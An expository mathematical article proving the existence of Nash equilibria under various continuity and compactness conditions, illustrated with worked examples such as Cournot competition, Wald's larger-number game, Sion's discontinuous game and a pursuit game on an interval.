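# Existence of Nash and Bayesian Nash Equilibria with Continuous and Discontinuous Payoffs

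## Equilibrium, continuity and fixed points

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of several people. Its best-known solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Economists use it to predict prices, bids and outputs, which is possible only if the game has an equilibrium.

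*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) shows that an equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many players and finitely many options for each, provided players may randomise. Players who choose prices, quantities or locations have infinitely many options, because these vary continuously, and payoffs in such games also tend to jump. Reny's survey *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (2020) gives several examples. A bidder's payoff jumps at the point where a bid stops losing. A firm loses its customers all at once when its price rises above its cheapest rival's. A producer with a fixed cost avoids all of that cost by producing exactly zero. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends on the shape of the strategy sets and on where and how the payoffs jump.

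### Strategic games and equilibrium

A strategic game consists of a finite set of players i = 1, …, n, a nonempty strategy set Xᵢ for each of them, and a payoff uᵢ(x) for each player at every strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The players choose simultaneously. Write x₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every player i and every yᵢ in Xᵢ.

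A strategy profile x is an ε-equilibrium, for a number ε ≥ 0, if uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) + ε for every player i and every strategy yᵢ available to i. If payoffs are in dollars, no player in a 0.01-equilibrium can gain more than a cent by changing only their own strategy. Approximate equilibria can exist where exact ones do not. For example, suppose a single player picks a number x from the interval [0, 1), which excludes 1, and receives x. The player has no best choice, but for any ε between 0 and 1 the choice 1 − ε is an ε-equilibrium.

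The value function vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is the supremum of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over all yᵢ, which is the highest payoff player i can reach or approach against x₋ᵢ. A strategy profile x is an ε-equilibrium exactly when vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ≤ ε for every player i.

An element of Xᵢ is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over Xᵢ, and the mixed extension of a game is the game in which players choose mixed strategies independently and receive expected payoffs. The mixed extension can have an equilibrium even when the original game has none, as in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the coins match and loses one unit if they differ. At each of the four pure profiles the loser gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If both players show heads with probability 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 0 from either action, so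 neither can gain by deviating and this is an equilibrium. Only pure deviations need checking in a mixed extension, because the payoff to a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs to pure ones and cannot exceed all of them.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so player 2 receives −u₁. The lower value of such a game is sup inf u₁, where player 1 chooses first and player 2 replies. The upper value is inf sup u₁, with the order reversed, and is never less than the lower value. If an equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of w, then player 1's strategy guarantees at least w and player 2's strategy holds player 1 to at most w, so both values equal w. Showing that the two values differ is therefore a quick way to prove that a zero-sum game has no equilibrium.

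### Conditions on strategy sets and payoffs

The existence theorems use a few conditions, which the table defines for subsets of the real line or functions on [0, 1]. The definitions extend to higher dimensions when distance replaces absolute value.

| Condition | Definition | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact set | Every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to a point of the set | [0, 1] | [0, 1), because 1 − 1/k converges to 1 |
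| Convex set | The set contains the segment between any two of its points | [0, 1] | {0, 1} |
| Quasiconcave function | For every c, the points with f(x) ≥ c form a convex set | f(x) = x² | f(x) = (x − 1/2)², which is at least 1/9 on [0, 1/6] and on [5/6, 1] only |
| Upper semicontinuous function | f(x) is never below the limits of nearby values | f(0) = 1, f(x) = 0 elsewhere | f(1) = 0, f(x) = x elsewhere |
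| Lower semicontinuous function | f(x) is never above the limits of nearby values | f(1) = 0, f(x) = x elsewhere | f(0) = 1, f(x) = 0 elsewhere |
| Lipschitz with constant L | \|f(x) − f(y)\| ≤ L\|x − y\| for all x, y | f(x) = x², with L = 2 | f(x) = √x, which is too steep near 0 |

A function is continuous when it is both upper and lower semicontinuous. In Euclidean space the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.

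Compactness and upper semicontinuity together give each player a best reply. If a sequence of player i's strategies has payoffs against x₋ᵢ that approach the supremum vᵢ(x₋ᵢ), then by compactness some subsequence converges to a strategy, and by upper semicontinuity that strategy yields at least vᵢ(x₋ᵢ), so the supremum is attained. Without upper semicontinuity, a best reply may not exist, as with the function in the table with f(1) = 0 and f(x) = x elsewhere, which approaches 1 as x approaches 1 but never equals 1. Quasiconcavity in the player's own strategy makes the set of best replies convex, since it is the set of strategies yielding at least vᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

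When payoffs are Lipschitz, the error from approximating a continuous strategy set by a finite grid is at most proportional to the grid spacing. Suppose each strategy set is [0, 1] and payoffs are Lipschitz in a player's own strategy with constant 2. If players are restricted to the grid 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, the game is finite and so has a mixed equilibrium. Every strategy in [0, 1] lies within 0.005 of a grid point, so a player can gain at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 by deviating off the grid. The grid equilibrium is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium of the original game.

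### The theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani and Glicksberg–Fan

Let B(x) be the set of profiles y in which every yᵢ is a best reply to x₋ᵢ. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when x ∈ B(x). Nash said that y "counters" x if y ∈ B(x), and he defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself. Proving that an equilibrium exists therefore means proving that B has a fixed point.

**Brouwer's theorem.** Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space and f a continuous function from S to S. Then f(x) = x for some x in S.

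On [0, 1], Brouwer's fixed point theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. If f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, its graph starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, so it meets the diagonal at a fixed point. A continuous function may have no fixed point if its domain is not compact. For example, (x + 1)/2 maps [0, 1) into itself, but equals x only at x = 1, which is outside the domain. A fixed point may also not exist if the domain is compact but not convex, as with a circle, where a quarter turn moves every point.

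Best replies seldom form a function, because a player can have several best replies to the same strategy. In matching pennies, player 1 should show heads if player 2 is more likely to show heads and tails if player 2 is more likely to show tails, but any strategy is a best reply if player 2 mixes evenly. The best-reply map B is therefore a correspondence, which assigns a set to each point. A correspondence φ has a closed graph if y ∈ φ(x) whenever xᵏ → x, yᵏ → y and yᵏ ∈ φ(xᵏ) for every k.

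**Kakutani's theorem.** Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space, and let φ assign to each x in S a nonempty convex subset of S. If φ has a closed graph, then some x in S belongs to φ(x).

*A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) first proved this for a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) and then extended it to all bounded closed convex sets. The result generalizes Brouwer's theorem to allow ties between best replies. When every φ(x) is a single point, a closed graph means φ is continuous, and the result reduces to Brouwer's theorem. An example on [0, 1] shows why both convex values and a closed graph are needed. If φ(x) is {1} for x below 1/2, {0} for x above 1/2, and the whole interval [0, 1] at x = 1/2, then 1/2 is a fixed point. If φ(1/2) is {0, 1} instead, the graph is still closed, but φ(1/2) is not convex and there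 is no fixed point. If φ(1/2) is {1}, all the values are convex, but there is still no fixed point. The graph is no longer closed, because points just above 1/2 map to 0, which does not belong to φ(1/2).

Nash's proof for finite games applies the theorem directly. If a player has k pure strategies, each mixed strategy is a list of k probabilities, and the set of these lists is compact and convex. Expected payoffs are continuous, so B has a closed graph. They are also linear in each player's own probabilities, so B has convex values.

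This argument fails when there are infinitely many pure strategies, because the set of mixed strategies can then be infinite-dimensional. For example, no fixed, finite number of coordinates can describe every probability distribution on [0, 1]. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

**The Glicksberg–Fan theorem.** Kakutani's theorem remains true when S is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space.

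A locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space is a vector space with a topology under which addition and scaling are continuous, distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, and every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one. For games, the relevant space is one of probability distributions with weak* convergence, where distributions μₖ converge to μ if the expectation of every continuous function under μₖ converges to its expectation under μ. The set of distributions on a compact strategy set is compact under this convergence. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, used this to show that every game with finitely many players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a mixed equilibrium. Payoffs need not be quasiconcave, because a player's expected payoff is always linear in their own mixed strategy.

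Continuity still matters. The point masses at 1/k converge to the point mass at 0 as k grows. If the payoff is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere, each point mass at 1/k earns 0, but the limit earns 1. So when strategies converge, their payoffs need not converge to the payoff of the limit strategy. Much of the later theory deals with this problem.

### Wald's game: no compactness

Two players each name a positive integer. Whoever names the larger number wins one unit from the other player, and neither wins anything if they tie. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces the game to a 1945 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald.

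There is no pure equilibrium, because a player who loses or ties can win by naming the opponent's number plus one. *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* (Holzman, 2025) gives a short proof that there is no mixed equilibrium either. For any mixed strategy of player 1 and any δ > 0, some integer t exceeds player 1's number with probability above 1 − δ, so player 2 wins with at least that probability by naming t. If player 1 names n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for instance, player 2 can name 11, which wins with probability 1023/1024, ties or loses with probability 1/2048 each, and earns 2045/2048 on average. (Holzman awards ties to player 1, but the argument is the same.) Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee more than −1, and by symmetry neither can player 2, so the lower value in mixed strategies is −1 and the upper value is +1.

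The game also has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. Suppose player 1 expects u at some mixed profile and player 2 expects −u. Each player can get as close as they like to 1 by naming a large enough number, so their possible gains come arbitrarily close to 1 − u and 1 + u, respectively. At least one of these limits is 1 or more, so at least one player can gain more than ε. At ε = 1 the game has many ε-equilibria. For example, if both players name 5, neither can gain more than 1 by deviating.

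The game in which the player who names the larger integer wins violates only one of Glicksberg's hypotheses, compactness. Distinct integers are at least one apart, so a convergent sequence of integers is eventually constant and every payoff function on them is continuous. If the players may use only the integers up to K, the unique equilibrium has both naming K. As K grows, these equilibria have no limit in the full game. Giving both players an extra strategy ∞ that beats every integer and ties with itself makes the strategy sets compact, and (∞, ∞) is an equilibrium. The payoff is now discontinuous, because player 1 loses at every profile (k, k + 1) but ties at their limit, (∞, ∞). This shows that compactness and continuity, which together guarantee a mixed equilibrium, are not necessary for one.

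Holzman's main result concerns win-lose games, in which one player wins and the other loses at every profile. The lower and upper values in mixed strategies are equal in such a game, and in every game obtained from it by deleting pure strategies, if and only if none of these games is a copy of Wald's larger-number game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had proved this under an extra restriction on the complexity of the payoff matrix.

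Khan and colleagues restore equilibrium by allowing a wider class of probabilities. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probabilities of the individual integers must sum to one. If additivity holds only for finitely many sets at a time, a player can give every single integer probability zero and still name some integer with probability one. When both players do this, switching to a particular integer gives neither player any chance of winning. However, such a pair of strategies does not determine the payoffs. Every division (r, −r) with r between −1 and 1 is an equilibrium payoff for some way of combining the two strategies. Considering only limits of equilibria of finite versions of the game narrows the possible payoffs to a win for either player or a tie.

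### Sion's game: a jump at one point

A game with compact convex strategy sets and quasiconcave payoffs can also lack a pure equilibrium. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that a zero-sum game on such sets has equal lower and upper values in pure strategies if player 1's payoff is quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous in player 1's own strategy, and quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in player 2's. A function is quasiconvex if its negative is quasiconcave. Under these conditions the values are attained, so a pure equilibrium exists. Sion also gave an example showing that the semicontinuity conditions cannot simply be dropped. In Reny's version of the example, which swaps the players' roles, x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1] and player 1 receives the following payoff from player 2.

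| | x₂ ≤ 1/2 | x₂ > 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 < x₁ < 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 can get 1 against any x₂, by choosing 0 if x₂ ≤ 1/2 and 1 if x₂ > 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 against any x₁, by choosing x₂ = 1 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 otherwise. There is therefore no pure equilibrium, since player 1's payoff would have to be both 1 and 0. The lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. At every pure profile one of the players can gain 1 by deviating, so there is also no pure ε-equilibrium for ε < 1.

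Only lower semicontinuity of player 1's payoff in x₂ fails, and only at (0, 1/2). When x₁ = 0, the payoff is 1 at x₂ = 1/2 and 0 just above, which violates lower semicontinuity. When x₁ = 1, it is 0 at x₂ = 1/2 and 1 just above, which lower semicontinuity permits. The payoff is upper semicontinuous in x₁, because for each x₂ it is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Both players' best replies are also convex. Player 1's are {0} or {1} for fixed x₂, and player 2's are [0, 1/2], (1/2, 1] or the whole interval for fixed x₁.

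Changing the payoff at that one point to u₁(0, 1/2) = 0 creates an equilibrium. Player 1 now gets 0 against x₂ = 1/2 whatever x₁ is, and player 2 can never do better than that, so (x₁, 1/2) is an equilibrium for every x₁. The payoff is still discontinuous elsewhere. At (0, 1/4), for example, player 1's payoff falls by 1 if x₁ moves slightly away from 0. Sion's theorem allows jumps of this kind, and later conditions such as better-reply security also distinguish jumps by how they affect the players' incentives to deviate.

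The original game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2 against any x₂. Player 2 also chooses 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, so x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 both yield 1/2 and everything between yields 0. This is in effect matching pennies with different payoffs. Not every discontinuous game on the unit square has a mixed equilibrium. A different game, which Sion published with Philip Wolfe in 1957, has no mixed ε-equilibrium for small ε.

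### Private signals

In a Bayesian game, players act on private information. Nature draws a state of the world ω from a set Ω according to a probability distribution P that all players know. Each player i alone observes the signal σᵢ(ω), often called the player's type, and then chooses an action from a set Aᵢ. Payoffs uᵢ(a, ω) may depend on both the action profile a and the state. In a market with two firms, for example, the state might be the pair of their production costs, with each firm observing only its own. A strategy is a measurable function βᵢ that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every signal. A profile of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each βᵢ maximises player i's expected payoff among all of i's strategies, given the strategies of the others. This is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic game whose strategies are the functions βᵢ and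 whose payoffs are expectations under P, so the fixed-point theorems can still be used. But even when signals and actions are numbers in [0, 1], each strategy is a function, so compactness and continuity become conditions on a space of functions.

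## Quantity competition and Kakutani's theorem

Two firms sell the same product. Firm i chooses a quantity qᵢ in [0, 1] and has no costs. The market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm i earns

uᵢ(q₁, q₂) = qᵢ(1 − q₁ − q₂).

If total output exceeds 1, the price is negative and the firms pay to get rid of their goods. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of competition in 1838. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) credit Cournot with formulating Nash's equilibrium concept for this special case.

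Completing the square gives firm i's best reply to the other firm's quantity qⱼ:

qᵢ(1 − qⱼ − qᵢ) = ((1 − qⱼ)/2)² − (qᵢ − (1 − qⱼ)/2)².

Only the last term depends on qᵢ, so the unique best reply is (1 − qⱼ)/2, and the value function is (1 − qⱼ)²/4. In equilibrium q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives q₁ − q₂ = (q₁ − q₂)/2, so q₁ = q₂ = 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. The firms would earn more, 1/8 each, if both produced 1/4, but either could then raise its profit to 9/64 by producing 3/8.

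With other demand and cost functions, the best-reply equations may be impossible to solve algebraically, and some have no solution. A general theorem gives conditions under which a solution exists.

### Existence with quasiconcave payoffs

**Theorem.** Suppose a game has finitely many players, each strategy set Xᵢ is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space, and each payoff uᵢ is continuous in the whole profile and quasiconcave in player i's own strategy. Then the game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

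The quantity game satisfies these conditions because each firm's profit is a downward-opening parabola in its own quantity. The proof shows that the best-reply correspondence B has nonempty convex values and a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem applies.

B has nonempty values because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Suppose instead that firm 1 must choose from [0, 1/3), which is not compact. Firm 2's best reply to any such q₁ is greater than 1/3. Firm 1's best reply to that quantity lies strictly between q₁ and 1/3, so firm 1 always wants to produce more. The only solution of the two best-reply equations has q₁ = 1/3, which firm 1 cannot choose, so the game has no equilibrium.

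An unbounded strategy set is often harmless, because a compact part of it contains every strategy that matters. A firm that could choose any q ≥ 0 would never produce more than 1, because it would then make a loss. Arrow and Debreu use the same idea for a whole economy. They enclose all attainable production and consumption plans in a large cube, find an equilibrium inside it, and show that this is still an equilibrium without the cube.

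B has convex values because payoffs are quasiconcave. This can fail when firms have a fixed cost. Suppose each firm pays 0.16 if it produces anything. Against a rival producing 0.2, the best positive quantity is 0.4, which earns 0.4² − 0.16 = 0, the same as staying out. The set of best replies is therefore {0, 0.4}, which is not convex. A firm stays out if its rival produces more than 0.2, so (1/3, 1/3) is no longer an equilibrium. The game still has two pure equilibria, (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), in which one firm is a monopolist. Other games without quasiconcavity, such as pursuit on an interval, have no pure equilibrium even though their payoffs are continuous.

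The closed graph follows from a theorem that Claude Berge proved in 1959. The version below assumes a fixed set of options, while Berge also allowed the set to vary continuously with z.

**Berge's maximum theorem.** Let f(y, z) be continuous, with y in a compact set Y. Then the maximum v(z) of f(y, z) over y is continuous in z, and the correspondence that maps z to the set of maximisers has a closed graph.

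To prove that the graph is closed, suppose that zᵏ → z and yᵏ → y, where each yᵏ maximises f(·, zᵏ). For every w in Y,

f(yᵏ, zᵏ) ≥ f(w, zᵏ).

Letting k → ∞ gives f(y, z) ≥ f(w, z), so y maximises f(·, z). To show that v is continuous, let zᵏ → z and suppose that v(zᵏ) does not converge to v(z). Then some subsequence of v(zᵏ) stays at least a fixed distance away from v(z). By compactness, a further subsequence has maximisers yᵏ that converge to some y, and y maximises f(·, z) by the argument above. Along this subsequence v(zᵏ) = f(yᵏ, zᵏ) converges to f(y, z) = v(z), which is a contradiction. Taking Y = Xᵢ and z = x₋ᵢ shows that each player's best-reply correspondence has a closed graph, so the product B of these correspondences does too.

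A closed graph still allows the set of best replies to grow suddenly. Suppose the price cannot fall below zero, so that firm i earns qᵢ · max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂). This payoff is continuous and quasiconcave but no longer concave. The best reply to qⱼ is still (1 − qⱼ)/2 when qⱼ < 1. When qⱼ = 1, the price is zero whatever firm i does, so every quantity in [0, 1] is a best reply.

Without continuity, the graph may not be closed. In Sion's game, player 1's only best reply to x₂ = 1/2 + 1/k is 1, but the only best reply to the limit x₂ = 1/2 is 0. However, the proof does not need full continuity. Reny describes a 1986 theorem by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who assumed, instead of continuity, only that each payoff uᵢ is upper semicontinuous and each value function vᵢ is lower semicontinuous. Suppose the replies yᵏ attain the values vᵢ(zᵏ). By upper semicontinuity, the limit y yields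 at least the limit of these values, which by lower semicontinuity is at least vᵢ(z), so y is a best reply to z. The game with fixed costs meets both conditions despite its jump at zero, and it falls outside the theorem only because its payoffs are not quasiconcave.

Finally, the set X of all strategy profiles is compact and convex because each Xᵢ is, so Kakutani's theorem gives a profile x in B(x), which is an equilibrium. Matching pennies in pure strategies shows why the strategy sets must be convex. Each player's set {heads, tails} is compact, the payoff functions are continuous, and every best reply is unique, but no profile is a best reply to itself.

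### Nash's theorem for finite games

**Nash's theorem.** Every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies for each has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

This is a special case of the theorem for quasiconcave payoffs. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, which is compact and convex. When player j chooses the pure strategy aⱼ with probability pⱼ(aⱼ), player i's expected payoff is

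Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) p₁(a₁) ⋯ pₙ(aₙ),

where the sum runs over all pure profiles. The expression is multilinear, which means that it is linear in each player's probabilities when the others' are fixed. It is therefore continuous in all the probabilities together and quasiconcave in each player's own.

Nash used Kakutani's theorem in his 1950 proof at the suggestion of the mathematician David Gale. Debreu (1975) traced the theorem to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth, and credited Nash with the theorem's first use in a problem of social equilibrium.

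Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that uses only Brouwer's theorem. Best replies can jump, so Nash replaced them with a continuous adjustment. At a given mixed profile, let g(a) be the amount a player would gain by switching to the pure strategy a, or 0 if switching would not help, and let G be the sum of these gains over all the player's pure strategies. The adjustment changes the probability p(a) to

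(p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

For example, suppose in matching pennies player 1 shows heads for certain and player 2 shows tails for certain. Player 1 loses one unit and would win one by switching to tails, so g(tails) = 2 and g(heads) = 0. The adjustment gives player 1 probabilities of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. Player 2 is already winning, so player 2's probabilities do not change.

Brouwer's theorem implies that this adjustment leaves some profile unchanged. The pure strategies that a player plays with positive probability cannot all earn more than the player's average payoff, so at least one of them has g(a) = 0. Its new probability is p(a)/(1 + G), which equals p(a) only if G = 0. So no player can gain by switching to any pure strategy at the fixed profile, and the profile is an equilibrium.

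Nash also used the adjustment to show that a finite game whose players are interchangeable has an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixed strategy. The quantity game with a fixed cost of 0.16 has no symmetric pure equilibrium. If both firms produce q > 0, each earns q(1 − 2q) − 0.16, which is negative because q(1 − 2q) is at most 1/8. If neither produces, each would gain by entering. But if the firms choose from a finite grid of quantities, Nash's result gives a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies.

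### Debreu's theorem

Economists often attribute the theorem for quasiconcave payoffs jointly to Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, but the three made different contributions. With the Glicksberg–Fan theorem, the same proof works for compact convex strategy sets in any locally convex Hausdorff space. Glicksberg himself applied the theorem to mixed equilibria in games.

The pure-strategy theorem is a special case of one in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem* (Debreu, 1952), where each player's available strategies can depend on what the others do. *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2015) gives the example of a shopper whose budget depends on wages and prices, which other people's choices determine. In Debreu's equilibrium, each player's strategy is available given the others' choices, and no other available strategy gives that player a higher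 payoff.

This theorem requires each player's set of available strategies to be nonempty and convex and to vary continuously with the others' choices. Continuity means that two conditions hold whenever a sequence of the others' choices converges. Any limit of available strategies must be available at the limit, and every strategy available at the limit must be a limit of strategies available along the sequence. Dasgupta and Maskin identify the use of the second condition, lower hemicontinuity, as the new step in Debreu's proof. It ensures that if a better strategy is available at the limit, strategies close to it were available along the sequence.

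An equilibrium may not exist if a firm's set of available quantities does not vary lower hemicontinuously with its rival's quantity. Suppose a regulator lets firm 1 produce only if firm 2 produces at least 0.4. Then no equilibrium exists. If q₂ is below 0.4, firm 1 produces nothing, and firm 2's best reply is 1/2, which is above 0.4. If q₂ is at least 0.4, firm 1 can choose any quantity in [0, 1], and mutual best replies require q₂ = 1/3, which is below 0.4. The correspondence from q₂ to firm 1's available quantities has nonempty, convex values and a closed graph, but it is not lower hemicontinuous, because the set shrinks abruptly from [0, 1] to {0} when q₂ drops below 0.4.

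Arrow and Debreu used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. The players in their construction are the consumers, the producers and a fictitious participant who chooses prices. This participant's payoff is the value of excess demand, so it gains by raising the prices of goods in short supply. Consumers can choose only what they can afford at the chosen prices, so the construction cannot be an ordinary game with fixed strategy sets.

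They also point out that Debreu originally stated the theorem for contractible sets, which can be shrunk continuously to a point within themselves. Every convex set is contractible, and so are some nonconvex sets, such as an L-shape. *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem* (Tesfatsion, 1975) relaxed the condition on best replies further, to acyclic sets. Roughly, these are connected sets without holes. The best replies 0 and 0.4 in the fixed-cost game do not form an acyclic set, because they are two separate points.

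### Lipschitz best replies

Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but not how many there are or how to find one. For example, when the price cannot fall below zero, the quantity game has a second equilibrium at (1, 1), where both firms earn nothing and neither can raise the price above zero alone. If best replies are unique and Lipschitz with a constant below 1, Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem gives a stronger result.

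Suppose f maps a closed subset of a Euclidean space to itself, and there is an L < 1 such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y, for all x and y in the subset. By the contraction theorem, f has exactly one fixed point, and the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), ... converges to it from any starting point x.

Each application of f multiplies the distance between successive points by at most L, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. If two fixed points are a distance d apart, then d ≤ Ld, so d = 0 and the fixed point is unique. The proof uses neither compactness nor convexity. It also works in complete spaces of functions, including the strategy spaces of firms with private cost signals.

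In the original two-firm game, where the price can be negative, the best-reply map sends (q₁, q₂) to ((1 − q₂)/2, (1 − q₁)/2). The map halves distances in the maximum norm, where the distance between two profiles is the larger of the differences in the two firms' quantities. So L = 1/2, and (1/3, 1/3) is the only equilibrium. If the firms start at (0, 0) and repeatedly apply this map, both produce 1/2, then 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. Their distance from the equilibrium halves each round and is 1/3072 after ten rounds.

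With three firms, each firm's best reply is (1 − q − r)/2, where q and r are its rivals' quantities. Each firm chooses a quantity in [0, 1/2], since no firm would produce more than the monopoly quantity of 1/2. If both rivals raise their output by t, the best reply falls by t, so the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 1 and the contraction theorem does not apply. Repeated best replies can fail to converge. From (0, 0, 0), all three firms move to 1/2 and then back to 0. The best-reply map is not a contraction in any metric, because it swaps these two profiles and so leaves the distance between them unchanged.

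The three-firm game still has an equilibrium by the theorem for quasiconcave payoffs, and algebra shows that it is unique. Each firm's best-reply equation reduces to qᵢ = 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃, so all three quantities equal the price, and the only solution is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

The firms converge to this equilibrium if each moves only halfway to its best reply at every step, because the adjustment map is then a contraction with constant 3/4 in Euclidean distance. From (0, 0, 0) the firms reach (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) in one step. From (1/2, 1/4, 0) the best replies are (3/8, 1/4, 1/8), so the firms move to (7/16, 1/4, 1/16), and the first and third firms' distances from 1/4 fall from 1/4 to 3/16.

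## Pursuit on an interval and Glicksberg's theorem

Two players each choose a point in [0, 1]. If player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, player 2 pays player 1

(x − y)².

Player 1 wants to maximize the distance between the players, and player 2 wants to minimize it. The strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoff is continuous, but player 1's payoff is not quasiconcave. Against y = 1/2, for example, player 1 receives (x − 1/2)², which is largest at the ends of the interval and smallest in the middle.

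Player 2's only best reply to x is y = x, which reduces the payment to 0. Player 1's best reply to y is the end of the interval farther from y, which makes the payment at least 1/4. A pure equilibrium would require the payment to be both 0 and at least 1/4, so none exists.

There is also no pure ε-equilibrium for ε < 1/8, even though the payoff is Lipschitz. If the payment is p, player 2 can gain p by moving to x, and player 1 can gain at least 1/4 − p by moving to the farther end. These gains add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Spirakis, 2015) studies games in which each player chooses a single point in a convex set and payoffs are Lipschitz, and notes that even approximate equilibria may not exist. The paper's algorithm either finds an ε-equilibrium or shows that the game has no exact equilibrium.

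### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Player 2's expected payment is then

y²/2 + (1 − y)²/2 = 1/4 + (y − 1/2)²,

so the best reply is y = 1/2. Against y = 1/2, both 0 and 1 earn player 1 exactly 1/4, and every other point earns less. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1/4.

There is no other equilibrium. If player 1's mixed strategy has mean m and variance s², player 2's expected payment is s² + (y − m)², so player 2 must choose y = m with certainty. If m were below 1/2, player 1's only best reply would be 1, which has mean 1. If m were above 1/2, the only best reply would be 0, which has mean 0. So m = 1/2, and player 1 must put equal probability on 0 and 1.

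### Existence by a fixed-point theorem

**Glicksberg's existence theorem.** Every game with finitely many players, nonempty compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

In the proof below, each strategy set Xᵢ is a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded subset of a Euclidean space. Glicksberg allowed any compact Hausdorff space, which requires nets (a generalisation of sequences). Let Δᵢ be the set of probability distributions on Xᵢ.

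*Δᵢ is weak\* compact.* Let μ₁, μ₂, … be distributions on Xᵢ. Some countable family f₁, f₂, … of continuous functions approximates every continuous function on Xᵢ uniformly. The expectations of f₁ are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence of the distributions. The expectations of f₂ converge along a further subsequence, and so on. Taking the kth term of the kth subsequence gives a single subsequence along which the expectation of every fᵣ converges, and therefore the expectation of every continuous function. By the Riesz representation theorem, these limits are the expectations under some distribution μ, so the subsequence converges weak\* to μ.

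*Expected payoffs are continuous.* In the pursuit game the payoff expands to x² − 2xy + y². The players randomise independently, so the expected payoff is

E[x²] − 2E[x]E[y] + E[y²].

Each of these expectations is of a continuous function of one player's strategy, so it converges when that player's distribution converges weak*. Other continuous payoffs may not be finite sums of products like this one. But by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, for any η > 0 there is a finite sum of products f₁(x₁)⋯fₙ(xₙ) of continuous functions that is within η of the payoff everywhere. The expectation of this sum converges and is always within η of the expected payoff. Since η is arbitrary, the expected payoff converges too.

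*Best replies form a convex set.* A player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own distribution, so the mixed best replies are exactly the distributions that put probability one on pure best replies. In the pursuit game, player 1's pure best replies to y = 1/2 are 0 and 1. The set {0, 1} is not convex, but the set of all distributions on it is.

*A fixed point exists.* Expected payoffs are continuous and each Δᵢ is compact, so best replies exist. Berge's maximum theorem implies that the best-reply correspondence has a closed graph. The product of the sets Δᵢ is a compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, so the Glicksberg–Fan theorem gives a profile that is a best reply to itself.

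Glicksberg proved the fixed-point theorem by reducing it to Kakutani's. Let φ be a correspondence on the compact convex set S with nonempty convex values and a closed graph. Choose a closed convex neighbourhood V of the origin that is symmetric (if v belongs to V, so does −v), and call two points V-close if their difference belongs to V. By compactness, S contains finitely many points such that every point of S is V-close to one of them. Let S_V be their convex hull, which is finite-dimensional. Map each x in S_V to the set of all points of S_V that are V-close to some point of φ(x). This map satisfies Kakutani's conditions, so it has a fixed point x_V, which is V-close to some point of φ(x_V). As V shrinks, the points x_V accumulate at some x in S, and x ∈ φ(x) because the graph is closed.

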